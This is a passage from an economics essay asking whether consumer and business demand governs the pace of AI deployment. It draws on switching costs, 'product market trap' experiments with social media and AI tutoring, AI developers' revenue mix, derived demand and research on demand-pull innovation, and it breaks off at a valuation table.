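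Stored memory gives a user a more solid reason to stay. An assistant that remembers her projects, her family's names and how she likes her letters written is more useful to her than an otherwise equally good one that doesn't. If it also has access to her email, calendar and bank, she has to set up each connection again if she switches. Developers compete on memory quality. Meta, for example, advertises its newest model as the leader in memory and long-running agent work, according to Patience.

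Even a small switching cost can keep a consumer with her current assistant. Suppose that setting up a new one takes her five hours, which she values at $20 an hour, and that it is worth $5 a month more to her. She needs twenty months to recover the $100, and by then another assistant may well be better. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, the finance chief of Fireblocks, a digital-asset company, says that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet because any developer might suddenly overtake the rest. If she expects the new assistant's lead to last six months, switching gains her only $30 in return for $100 of her time, so she is better off staying. Rapid progress therefore encourages switching by a developer who can change models in an afternoon, but discourages it among people with a lot to set up.

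Firms also face switching costs. A company that has tuned hundreds of prompts to one model, trained its staff on it and had lawyers approve the contract must repeat much of that work to switch to another. Testing adds to the cost. Kulp describes a software company, SmartBear, that was running an extensive experiment before it moved any prompts to open-weight models. Cloud contracts can also limit switching, since large customers often commit to a minimum spend with one provider over several years. But the big cloud providers host models from several developers, so a firm committed to one cloud may still be free to change models.

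Customers can also find it hard to take back data they have handed over. According to O'Brien, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that customers of the leading developers give up their proprietary data in addition to paying for tokens. He was promoting Microsoft's own approach at the time. So far, the data market leaders collect has not kept competitors out. O'Brien describes new open models from the Chinese start-ups Moonshot and Zhipu as nearly matching the top American ones at a fraction of the price.

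Free credits like those Pylon received are consistent with either strong or weak lock-in. They could be the first stage of the "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing that Farrell and Klemperer describe, in which sellers attract customers with low prices and charge them more once they are locked in. Suppliers may also have to offer credits because their customers can leave at any time. If lock-in is strong, prices for established customers should eventually rise. On Vercel's marketplace the average price per token fell by 23.2 per cent in August, though presumably in part because customers moved to cheaper models.

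### Changing suppliers and giving up AI

The companies that moved to cheaper models all kept using AI. The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reports that AT&T plans to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models flat by using open models more. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reports that routing cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by as much as 56 per cent. At that saving, a fixed budget buys more than twice as much AI as before. AT&T's decision limits Anthropic's sales to AT&T, but it gives AT&T no reason to deploy AI more slowly.

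It is less clear how much lower prices raise total use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found overall demand fairly insensitive to price, because firms pay what they must for critical tasks. It also found some evidence that very cheap models raised total use by leading people to use AI for many more tasks. Speakers at a conference held by The Information said that open models and price cuts were letting business customers control their costs while getting "as much or more out of AI" (*Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*). Among consumers, sessions at the six chatbots Graphite tracks grew by 37 per cent in the year to September 2026, while people were adding second and third assistants.

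Easy switching might still slow progress at the frontier, even as existing models spread faster. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) notes that customers' efforts to control costs could hold back the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would leave them with less money to develop new models.

Athey's two scenarios for the AI market link easier switching to wider adoption. In the closed scenario, a few developers dominate, prices are high and adoption is slower. In the open one, users can combine and exchange models, competition keeps prices down and adoption is widespread. Farrell and Klemperer favour policies that make rival products compatible. One example would be a rule that let people take their chat history and connected accounts to a new assistant. It would give users more power over OpenAI or Google, and would probably lead more people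 to use AI.

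## The pressure to keep up with other users

A consumer who switches to another AI assistant loses some time and data. She may lose more by giving up AI altogether if the people around her keep using it. A pupil who writes her own essays, for example, competes for grades with classmates who have AI's help. Her family can cancel its subscription in a minute, but she may then be worse off than before anyone in the class had one.

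In Rohlfs's model of the video telephone, the network's growth doesn't affect people who never join, so the model leaves out this loss. The fourth premise requires that people can refuse AI without losing much, which depends partly on how other people's use affects them.

### Two measures of what a product is worth

Economists usually value a product by asking how much money a user would accept to give it up while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, set a second measure beside this one. Let u(x, X) be what a person gets from the product in dollars, where x is 1 if she uses it and 0 if she doesn't, and X is the share of other people who use it. The price is p, and u(0, 0), her position in a world without the product, is set at zero. For a user,

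Individual surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)

Product market surplus = u(1, X) − p

A user's individual surplus is how much better off they are than if they alone gave up the product, while their product market surplus is how much better off they are than if nobody used it. If other people's use harms those who abstain, individual surplus overstates the product's benefit to its users. Someone with a positive individual surplus but a negative product market surplus will buy the product and wish it did not exist, which Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap.

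Suppose an AI tutor costs $20 a month and saves each family at a school $5 worth of time. Parents also care how their child's grades compare with other children's. They value their child being the only pupil with the tutor at $30 a month, and would pay the same amount to avoid their child being the only one without it. The advantage shrinks and the disadvantage grows in proportion to the share of other families who have the tutor.

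| Other families with the tutor | Product market surplus of a family that buys | Position of a family that abstains | Individual surplus from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Half | $0 | −$15 | $15 |
| All | −$15 | −$30 | $15 |

Each family is $15 a month better off buying the tutor than not, whatever the others do, so every family buys it. Their advantages then cancel out, and each family pays $20 for $5 worth of time. Each would vote to abolish the tutor and would pay up to $15 a month to do so.

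Now suppose the parents learn that the tutor weakens their children's skills, a harm they value at $10 a month. Individual surplus falls to $5 and product market surplus to −$25. Every family likes the tutor less but still buys it, so a seller who tracked only the number of subscriptions would not notice the change.

A few enthusiasts can start such a trap. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a model by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton. In it, "instigators" join a network early for the visibility and status, and "resistors" who dislike it join later because staying out has become worse than joining.

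### TikTok, Instagram and maps

In 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues measured both kinds of surplus in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first found how much each user would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. They then described a mass deactivation, to be carried out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and asked how much a user would need if the other participants were also offered money to leave. Finally, each student chose whether everyone, including her, would leave or stay, with varying sums of money attached. One randomly chosen student's answer would decide for all the participants at her university, and the researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss.

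TikTok users wanted $55 on average to leave alone, but they would have paid $24 on average to have everyone leave.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users required if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay to have everyone leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who preferred that everyone leave | 60% | 46% |
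| Average amount non-users would pay to have everyone leave | $65 | $39 |
| Non-users who preferred that everyone leave | 83% | 56% |

The difference between users' two surpluses is the average cost they expected from being left out, about $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. Non-users, who actually bear that cost, would pay $65 and $39 to end it. Their figures should be somewhat lower, since the people who mind being left out the least are the most likely to stay off a platform. The rough agreement makes the users' answers more believable, although the Instagram group included only 25 non-users.

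Users varied widely around these averages. The median TikTok user would have paid about $10 to be rid of the platform, while the median Instagram user would have needed to be paid about $10 to give it up. Instagram was therefore a trap for a large minority of its users in the experiment and a benefit to most of the others.

To test whether students simply enjoyed voting against technology companies, the researchers put the same questions to users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, where one person's use hardly affects anyone else. Product market surplus was again lower than individual surplus, so dislike of phones or of large companies may explain part of the gap. But product market surplus stayed large and positive, and only 5 per cent of respondents would have preferred a world without the apps. Among people who used a social media platform but wished it didn't exist, 76 per cent on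 Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok mentioned the fear of missing out. A third of those on TikTok mentioned addiction, which is a separate reason to doubt that use shows approval.

Only 57 per cent of the students who used TikTok and 46 per cent of those who used Instagram agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who declined seem to have liked the platforms more. Asked hypothetically, 57 per cent of the Instagram users who took part preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39 per cent of those who declined. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall figure of about 47 per cent.

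The mass deactivation also never took place, because the researchers did not recruit enough students at any university. Students in the Instagram experiment had put the chance of it happening at 45 per cent on average, so most probably took the choice seriously. But a month's break on one campus is a much smaller change than abolishing a platform. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, little more than half the share who chose the campus-wide break.

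In a separate survey of 500 Americans by Bursztyn and colleagues, 91 per cent of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new iPhone every other year instead of every year. The question was hypothetical, and some owners may have assumed that each new model would then be a bigger improvement. Still, anyone who just wanted to upgrade less often could skip a year without Apple changing its schedule. The answers suggest that people can keep buying from a company while wanting it to slow down, perhaps because other people's new phones make their own feel old.

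### What parents would pay for AI

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for the same pressure in demand for AI. In their main experiment, 993 American parents of teenagers stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium subscription, worth $60, to a leading AI model for their child's education. One parent in a hundred would receive either the subscription or a randomly drawn sum of money, whichever they had said they valued more, so parents had a reason to answer honestly. Each parent gave four answers, one for each case in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in the state used AI.

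Parents' willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-point increase in peer use, from roughly $17 in the lowest case to $28 in the highest, an increase of more than 60 per cent. Even $28 is less than half the subscription's price, so peer pressure alone would not persuade the average parent to buy at full price. It might persuade parents who were already close to buying, and it could matter more for free versions.

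All these parents read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they are using it. About half, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had studied with GPT scored nearly 20 per cent lower on a later test without it. After reading this, they expected AI, on average, to harm cognitive skills, while the other parents still expected it to help. Yet they were willing to pay only 36 cents less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

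The warning did raise support for a ban. Among the warned parents, 57 per cent said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI and that all learn as they did before, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents. The researchers' counts imply that about nine in ten of the parents who favoured a ban had a teenager who used AI at least occasionally.

This resembles the pattern in the tutor example, where a harm of $10 would lower what each family would pay by $10, even though all of them would keep buying. In the experiment, however, willingness to pay hardly changed. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest this may be because a child's skills are worth less if her classmates' skills are declining too, so parents who expect a general decline have less reason to protect their own child's. Some parents may also have planned to supervise their child more closely.

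A second experiment, with 999 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, qualifies this result. It was almost identical, except that the parents did not read about the short-run benefits. This time the warning cut willingness to pay by $4.22, or about a fifth, and made parents about a third less responsive to peer use. The version published in 2026, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, says the warning had "little effect on individual demand", which fits the main experiment better than this one. Parents can apparently act on bad news about AI when nobody reminds them of the benefits to their child, but outside an experiment, advertisements and other parents often will.

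The parents' own answers also suggest that pressure only partly explains why they allow AI. When the researchers asked those who favoured a ban why they let their child use it, the most common type of answer, given by about 20 per cent, was that the child would otherwise fall behind. Others allowed AI only for hobbies, restricted its use, or said they couldn't control it. A parent can let her son make pictures with AI and want it kept out of the classroom without being under pressure to keep up.

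### Whether other people's use is a sign of quality

Parents might pay more for AI when other teenagers use it because they take its popularity as evidence that it works. If so, the extra demand would reflect learning and would be no reason to doubt that buyers approve. Hayek had this kind of learning in mind when he defended wants that people pick up from each other.

Two further experiments tested this. In one, 200 parents imagined that either 20 or 80 per cent of teenagers used AI, and support for a ban was almost the same in both groups. In the other, Bursztyn and colleagues told 674 parents that, according to earlier surveys, either about 40 or about 80 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI. Parents who saw the higher number did not rate Claude Pro, the subscription offered in the earlier experiments, significantly better. They also did not think AI literacy was significantly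 more important to their child's future.

These results count against learning as the main explanation, but they don't exclude it. The two groups in the larger test ended up only 15 points apart in how many teenagers they thought used AI. In the main experiment, a gap of that size corresponded to a difference of less than $3 in willingness to pay, so any change in perceived quality behind that difference could be too small to detect.

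The main experiment may also have exaggerated the effect of peers. Parents gave all four answers together and could see that only the share of other users changed, which may have encouraged them to raise their bids as that share rose. Only half of those who tried the comprehension question passed it and continued, so the remaining sample was better at following an unusual auction than most parents would be, though that doesn't obviously make them more anxious about falling behind.

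The ban question offered parents two extremes and no option for limited or supervised use. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), which gave parents more options, reports that 57.6 per cent of parents of middle and high school students wanted materials on responsible AI use in all classes, most of them in limited ways. Some of the parents who chose a ban might have preferred a tutor that gives hints instead of answers.

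### Adults at work

Schools rank children against each other and selective colleges have a fixed number of places, so one pupil's gain is often another's loss. Most uses of AI are less competitive. A chatbot that helps a tenant complain about a leak doesn't harm tenants who write their own letters. But a chatbot that polishes job applications may make everyone else's look worse.

Work falls between these cases. In a 2026 survey by the testing organisation ETS, 65 per cent of workers said they used AI mainly to stay competitive, and 60 per cent felt pressure to adopt it before they were ready. ETS has an interest in workers worrying about their skills, and other surveys find less rivalry. CPA Practice Advisor's *43% of Workers Say Their AI Skills Are Behind What They Need* reported that 39 per cent were concerned coworkers who adopted AI faster would gain an advantage. SHRM's *Navigating AI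 in the Workplace* (2026) found that 45 per cent of entry-level and early-career professionals felt pressure to use AI. That pressure could come from managers as easily as from colleagues, and workers can't escape a manager's instruction by agreeing among themselves to use AI less.

In a Henley Business School survey of 2,900 full-time workers, 63 per cent said they sometimes chose not to use AI tools available to them (described in the University of Georgia's *Using AI at work*, 2026).

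Workers can also face pressure to avoid AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations and told them a good evaluation could lead to more work. They followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see them doing so, and they performed worse. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found across 13 studies that people paid less to workers who had used AI. A freelancer who refuses AI may therefore work more slowly but earn a higher rate.

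This penalty may not last as AI becomes more common. In an online experiment, *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that choosing AI led to more regret, but the effect was smaller when AI use was the norm. If the same holds in offices, early users risk disapproval, but once AI use is the norm, people who still refuse it risk falling behind. Social pressure would then speed up adoption instead of slowing it.

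None of these workplace studies measured product market surplus. A worker may use AI to stay competitive and still be glad it exists, because it removes the dullest part of her job. To find out how many workers are trapped, a researcher would have to ask how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI while others in their profession continued, and how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for the whole profession to stop.

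### Reading sales as approval

A purchase shows that the buyer's individual surplus is positive, and for products like Maps that is good evidence that she is glad the product exists. But when going without a product gets worse as more people adopt it, sales can rise while approval falls. In the tutor example, the share of families who buy rises from none to all as each buyer's product market surplus drops from $15 to −$15. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) similarly expect early adopters to be mostly people who benefit from a platform, and people caught in the trap to make up a growing share of those who join later. The respondent to the British survey who uses AI every day and wishes it "wasn't a thing" might be caught in such a trap.

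Sellers can also increase demand by making it worse to go without their product. People without an account can't read comments on TikTok or full threads on X. These restrictions give them a reason to join without improving anything for members.

Pressure to keep up could speed a decline in AI use as well as a rise. If parents respond to falling use as they do to rising use, every ten-point drop in the share of teenagers using AI would reduce what the remaining families would pay by $1.83, and some of them might stop too. But the first families to stop would face the greatest disadvantage, since nearly everyone else would still be using it.

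In principle, a company could sell people a way to stop together. Some of the researchers behind the social media experiments have founded one, Nomo, which works with retailers to encourage groups to spend time away from social media. They call it an open question whether many people will take this up. Even when the other students had been asked to leave TikTok, users wanted $39 on average to stay away for a month, so members of such a group would be tempted to return. A school can enforce a limit on AI for a whole class, but a parent cannot do that by cancelling her own subscription.

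## Firms and governments as the main buyers

A consumer who cancels an AI subscription costs the developer $20 a month. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). They paid roughly $8.3 billion, about what 46 million people on a $20 monthly plan would have paid over the same period.

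The fifth premise is that consumers matter either directly or through the firms that serve them. Most of the money now comes from firms, so the premise depends mainly on consumers' influence through those firms.

### Who pays for AI

In June 2026, eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* put enterprise clients at 80 per cent of Anthropic's business. Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* reports a different measure from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October, ahead of its stock-market listing. Usage-based sales, in which customers pay according to how much they run the models, supplied 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of the year.

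The two figures count different things. Usage-based sales include hobbyists who pay by the token and leave out companies that pay a flat monthly fee for each employee. But together the figures suggest that consumers supply roughly a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

Much of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers. More than 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and about 250 spent at least $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that a given group of customers spent about nine times as much as it had a year earlier. Total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times that of a year earlier. If both figures cover the same kinds of sales, roughly three-quarters of that revenue came from customers Anthropic already had.

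OpenAI earned about 60 per cent of its revenue from consumers at the start of 2026, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had expected business revenue to catch up by the end of the year, but on 14 August she told shareholders that it had already overtaken consumer revenue. In July alone, business revenue grew by 32 per cent and consumer revenue by 20 per cent. By the third quarter, businesses supplied more than half of OpenAI's roughly $10 billion in revenue, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026).

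Together, the two companies earned about $27 billion in that quarter, of which consumers paid roughly $8 billion, or 30 per cent. If consumers cut their spending by a fifth, the combined revenue would fall by about 6 per cent. This estimate is rough because it applies eMarketer's June figure to Anthropic's later revenue. It also leaves out Google and Meta, whose consumer services are funded mostly by advertisers.

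Business and consumer use also overlap. An accountant who pays for ChatGPT on her own card and uses it for her clients' tax returns probably counts as a consumer.

### Governments as customers

Direct government purchases look small by comparison. In July 2025 the United States Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if the department spent the full amount, Anthropic's contract would equal little more than 1 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for a dollar, and accepting such an offer is no better evidence of willingness to pay than using a free chatbot.

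Governments matter more for the fifth premise because the people they serve usually can't go elsewhere. A customer who dislikes her electricity supplier's AI agent can at least look for another supplier, but someone claiming a disability benefit can't take her claim to another benefits office, and the office doesn't lose income if she is unhappy. She can complain or vote, but those aren't forms of consumer demand.

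A government can also clash with a supplier for reasons unrelated to consumers. Anthropic's prospectus lists the company's legal dispute with the Department of War (the Defense Department) among the risks to its business.

### How many firms use AI

Official surveys find that most firms still don't use AI. At the end of 2025, about 18 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. The bureau had just started asking about AI use in any business function. When it asked only about producing goods and services, the figure was around a tenth. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. Among firms with at least 250 employees, more than half did.

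Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, reported a much higher rate, with more than two in five of its American customers paying for AI in late 2025. Its customers include many technology companies and start-ups, whereas the Census Bureau's sample represents all employers. Payment records also count different things from a survey. They miss free chatbots and AI features inside software that a firm already buys, but they include subscriptions that one team pays for without the survey respondent knowing.

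Ramp's data are better for following competition between suppliers. Axios used them to report that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April 2026.

A survey that counts each firm once gives a barbershop as much weight as a bank with 50,000 employees. In *AI Adoption in America* (2024), Kristina McElheran and colleagues used a Census Bureau survey of 850,000 firms that covered 2017. Fewer than 6 per cent of the firms used AI, but weighting them by employment raised the figure to just over 18 per cent, because most very large firms used it. A fairly small number of managers at large companies can therefore decide whether much of the workforce has AI.

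### How consumers could still govern

A firm buys AI to help make products it hopes to sell, so its demand for AI depends on demand for those products. Economists call this derived demand. Alfred Marshall's example, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), was the plasterer, whom builders hire only because people want houses. Consumers could therefore, in principle, control the speed of AI deployment without buying AI themselves. If they bought less from firms that used AI, those firms would have a reason to use less of it.

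Suppose a product sells for 100 and costs 80 to make, which leaves a profit of 20 on each sale. AI reduces the cost to 74 and raises the profit to 26. The firm breaks even on adopting AI if it keeps 20/26 of its old sales, or 77 per cent, so it loses by adopting only if more than 23 per cent of its sales disappear. In general, if m is the profit per sale before AI and s is the saving, the break-even loss of sales is

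s / (m + s)

| Profit per sale before AI | Saving from AI | Loss of sales at which the firm breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 55% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 6 | 23% |
| 20 | 12 | 38% |
| 60 | 6 | 9% |

Consumers have the least power over firms with thin margins, such as discount retailers, because each lost sale costs those firms little compared with what AI saves them on the remaining sales. Consumers have more power over luxury brands, whose margins are wider. Overheads also increase consumers' power. If 30 of the original 80 is rent and other costs that stay the same when sales fall, each lost sale costs the firm 50 instead of 20, and the break-even loss drops from 23 to 11 per cent.

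Even so, 11 per cent is a lot of customers to lose over a production method. If half of a firm's customers learn that it uses AI, and a tenth of those leave because of it, the firm loses 5 per cent of its sales. The studies in which people paid less to workers who had used AI show that buyers can punish its use, but the participants knew that the workers had used it. Policyholders seldom know whether an AI system read their insurance claims, and shoppers can't tell whether one planned the lorry routes for their groceries.

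AI is also a small part of most firms' costs. Office workers on Anthropic's enterprise plan who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. For an employee who costs $6,000 a month, that is little more than 1 per cent. A standard formula, which John Hicks developed from Marshall's work, shows why this matters. If a firm can buy its other inputs at a fixed price and competes in an ordinary market, the elasticity of its demand for AI with respect to AI's price is

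κη + (1 − κ)σ

Here κ is AI's share of costs, η is how strongly consumers respond to the price of the final product, and σ is how readily the firm can replace other inputs with AI. With κ at 0.01, η at 2 and σ at 1.5, the firm's elasticity of demand for AI is about 1.51. If consumers became twice as sensitive to price, it would rise only to about 1.53. At such a small cost share, how much AI the firm buys depends almost entirely on whether AI can replace its other inputs.

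Competition makes punishment harder still. Suppose every rival in the example adopts AI and competition drives the price down to 94. A firm that refuses AI still has costs of 80, so it earns 14 on each sale while the others earn 20. To earn as much as they do, it must either sell 43 per cent more or find customers who will pay 100 for what everyone else sells at 94. People who dislike AI have to pay extra to avoid it, and shoppers who look for the lowest price reward the firms that use it. Consumers can therefore speed up AI deployment without wanting AI themselves, much as buyers of tobacco sped up the electrification of factories.

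Many firms that use AI also sell to other firms, which dilutes consumers' influence further. The legal start-up Harvey buys AI models and sells to law firms, which advise companies that sell to the public. A shopper's objection to AI-written contracts would have to pass through three businesses to reach a developer.

### Why firms adopt AI

Managers seldom decide whether to buy AI based on how their customers feel about it. Rijo's summary of the Anthropic prospectus lists several things that might deter a business, including confident wrong answers, changing usage limits and the withdrawal of older models. All of them concern how well the product works for the firm, and its customers are involved only if they receive the wrong answers.

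Firms have also been buying AI before seeing results. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent of firms reported that it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That expectation is a good reason to buy, but it comes partly from what sellers promise and what competitors appear to be doing. A firm that fears a rival will use AI to undercut its prices may adopt AI even if it doubts the promised gains.

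Once a firm has bought AI, its managers often press employees to use it. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI well was now a basic expectation and that teams would have to show why AI couldn't do the work before they could hire. The executives who praised heavy token use went further by rewarding use whether or not it accomplished anything. When a worker runs an unnecessary AI agent to meet a target, she adds to the developer's revenue by producing something that neither she nor her firm's customers wanted.

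Employers' encouragement seems to have a large effect on whether workers use chatbots. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, 83 per cent had used them, compared with 47 per cent of those whose employers did not. Some of the difference may arise because employers encourage chatbot use where chatbots are most useful.

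### Workers who bring their own AI

The 47 per cent also show that many workers use AI without being asked to. Some do so against their employer's rules or without its knowledge, which managers call "shadow AI". In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people, 78 per cent of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from a project at MIT, reported that only about 40 per cent of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, while workers at more than 90 per cent regularly used personal ones for their jobs.

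Both sources have limitations. Microsoft sells AI to employers and benefits if those employers think their staff already want it, and the MIT project relied on a few dozen interviews and a survey of 153 managers. But the findings of both are hard to reconcile with the idea that employers are forcing AI on unwilling staff. An employee who pays $20 a month of her own money for a chatbot her employer forbids shows clearer demand than almost anyone else in the market.

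She still wants AI as a worker, perhaps to go home earlier or keep up with a colleague, and she would probably cancel if she changed jobs. Her employer's customers might object to having their details in her personal account, but they have no part in the decision. Unapproved use therefore supports the view that people want AI, but it doesn't give consumers control over firms. It can even weaken an employer's control, since staff may go ahead with AI when the firm has decided to adopt it slowly.

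### The 2026 revolt against AI bills

Defenders of the claim that buyers set the pace can reasonably reply that firms are buyers too, and often know better than consumers what they are getting. If firms stop spending because AI costs too much or achieves too little, demand is governing the speed of deployment, as these defenders say it should.

Firms pushed back on the cost of AI in 2026. Around the beginning of June, Sam Altman called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios. Bain had just published a survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 per cent of which reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. But firms, too, can use a great deal of AI without having decided to buy that much. One consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month.

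Firms that decide to cut back can do so quickly. Franzen reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. A firm that pays by usage can therefore reduce its bill within weeks. Anthropic itself has signed contracts that require it to pay for computing power over many years. If its five largest customers each cut their spending by a fifth, it would lose 5 per cent of its revenue. Consumers would have to cut their spending by about a quarter to have the same effect.

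So far, buyers seem to be bargaining more than retreating. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). These percentages exaggerate the slowdown because the company had become much larger. In dollars, revenue grew by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third, a slowdown of about a fifth. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52 per cent.

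Some of the slowdown may have been unrelated to demand. Anthropic disclosed that it had at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply, and it paid heavily for short-term capacity in the third quarter. Some customers may also have moved to OpenAI, whose enterprise sales more than doubled between July and late September (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). OpenAI's total revenue rose by roughly half in the third quarter. Even if firms were unhappy with their bills, they spent far more on the two companies combined than in the spring.

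Developers have responded to complaints about cost by making AI cheaper to use. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, which would let a fixed budget cover about two-thirds more tasks. As with AT&T's model routing, complaints about price therefore need not slow deployment. Lower prices do little to resolve complaints that AI doesn't work, because firms still have to redo the results. If the gains that executives forecast fail to appear, corporate demand could weaken despite discounts.

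### Buyers in place of consumers

The fifth premise is much more plausible if it refers to buyers in general. Firms provide most of the revenue, they can measure at least some of what they gain, and many can cut back at short notice. The premise is then almost true by definition, since whoever pays for AI is a buyer, but it leaves open whether developers would slow down if buyers cut back.

Replacing "consumers" with "buyers", however, moves the decision from the public to managers, a few of whom have far more influence than millions of households. Consumers still affect those managers through sales, but only weakly when AI is hidden, cheap or common among competitors. Their influence is strongest where they deal with the AI directly and can easily go elsewhere, as they might if a restaurant chain replaced the staff who take orders with AI.

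The change also weakens the moral appeal of consumer sovereignty. A person's choice to buy something for herself is some evidence that she is better off, whereas a firm's choice to buy AI is evidence that the firm expects to profit. In the worked example, the 6 saved on each sale might come from wasting less material or from dismissing phone staff. The firm's accounts record the same gain either way, because they count the dismissed workers' wages as a saving and leave out what the workers lose.

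## Investment made ahead of demand

Lower demand for AI from firms and consumers would slow deployment only if developers responded, for example by spending less on new models and data centres. The sixth premise requires such a response. Economists have good evidence that inventors follow the market, but inventors and their backers act on the sales they expect. Anthropic has made commitments, mostly for computing power, that run until 2045.

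### Evidence that markets steer invention

In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler compared American patents with investment in the industries that used the inventions. He found that patenting of railway equipment rose and fell soon after railways' spending on it did. Similarly, inventors lost interest in improving horseshoes once engines began to replace horses, though they showed no sign of running out of improvements. Economists call the view that demand stimulates invention the demand-pull thesis.

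David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg criticised the research behind this thesis in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979). Many researchers had counted any invention that met a need as a response to demand. But people have countless needs, most of which go unmet for centuries, so a need can't explain why an invention came when it did. Plenty of people in 1965, for example, would have liked a computer that could answer their questions. Invention can also make a market grow. If a new process makes steel cheaper, people buy more of it without wanting it any more than before. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand matters, but they thought nobody had shown that it governs innovation.

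In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn studied how demand affects the development of new drugs. They needed changes in demand that new drugs could not have caused, so they used the ageing of the American population. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the potential market grew for drugs that middle-aged people use and shrank for those that young adults use. Acemoglu and Linn measured each market by the number and income of people in each age group, weighted by how much that group typically spends on each type of drug. They compared the size of these markets with drug approvals between 1970 and 2000. When a potential market was 1 per cent larger, companies brought out 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs for it.

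Pierre Dubois and colleagues found a much weaker response in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), estimating an elasticity of about 0.23. At that elasticity, companies would bring out about 5 per cent fewer new drugs if a market shrank by a fifth, compared with about 60 per cent fewer at an elasticity of 4. Demand steers drug research, but nobody knows how strongly. Since a new drug usually takes ten years or more to develop, companies have to act on forecasts of how many patients there will be.

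### Why one bad year may not matter

AI investors also pay for future sales. A standard formula for the value of a business whose profits grow at a steady rate is

V = π / (r − g)

Here π is next year's profit, r is the yearly return investors require and g is the yearly profit growth they expect. If r is 12 per cent and g is 7 per cent, the business is worth 20 times next year's profit.

| What changes | Value (multiple of the original π) | Change in value |
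|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | – |
| Profit is a fifth lower for one year, then recovers | 19.8 | −1% |
| Profit is a fifth lower for good | 16.0 | −20% |
| Expected growth falls from 7 to 5 per cent | 14.3 | −29% |
| Expected growth falls to 5 per cent and the required return rises to 14 per cent | 11.1 | −44% |

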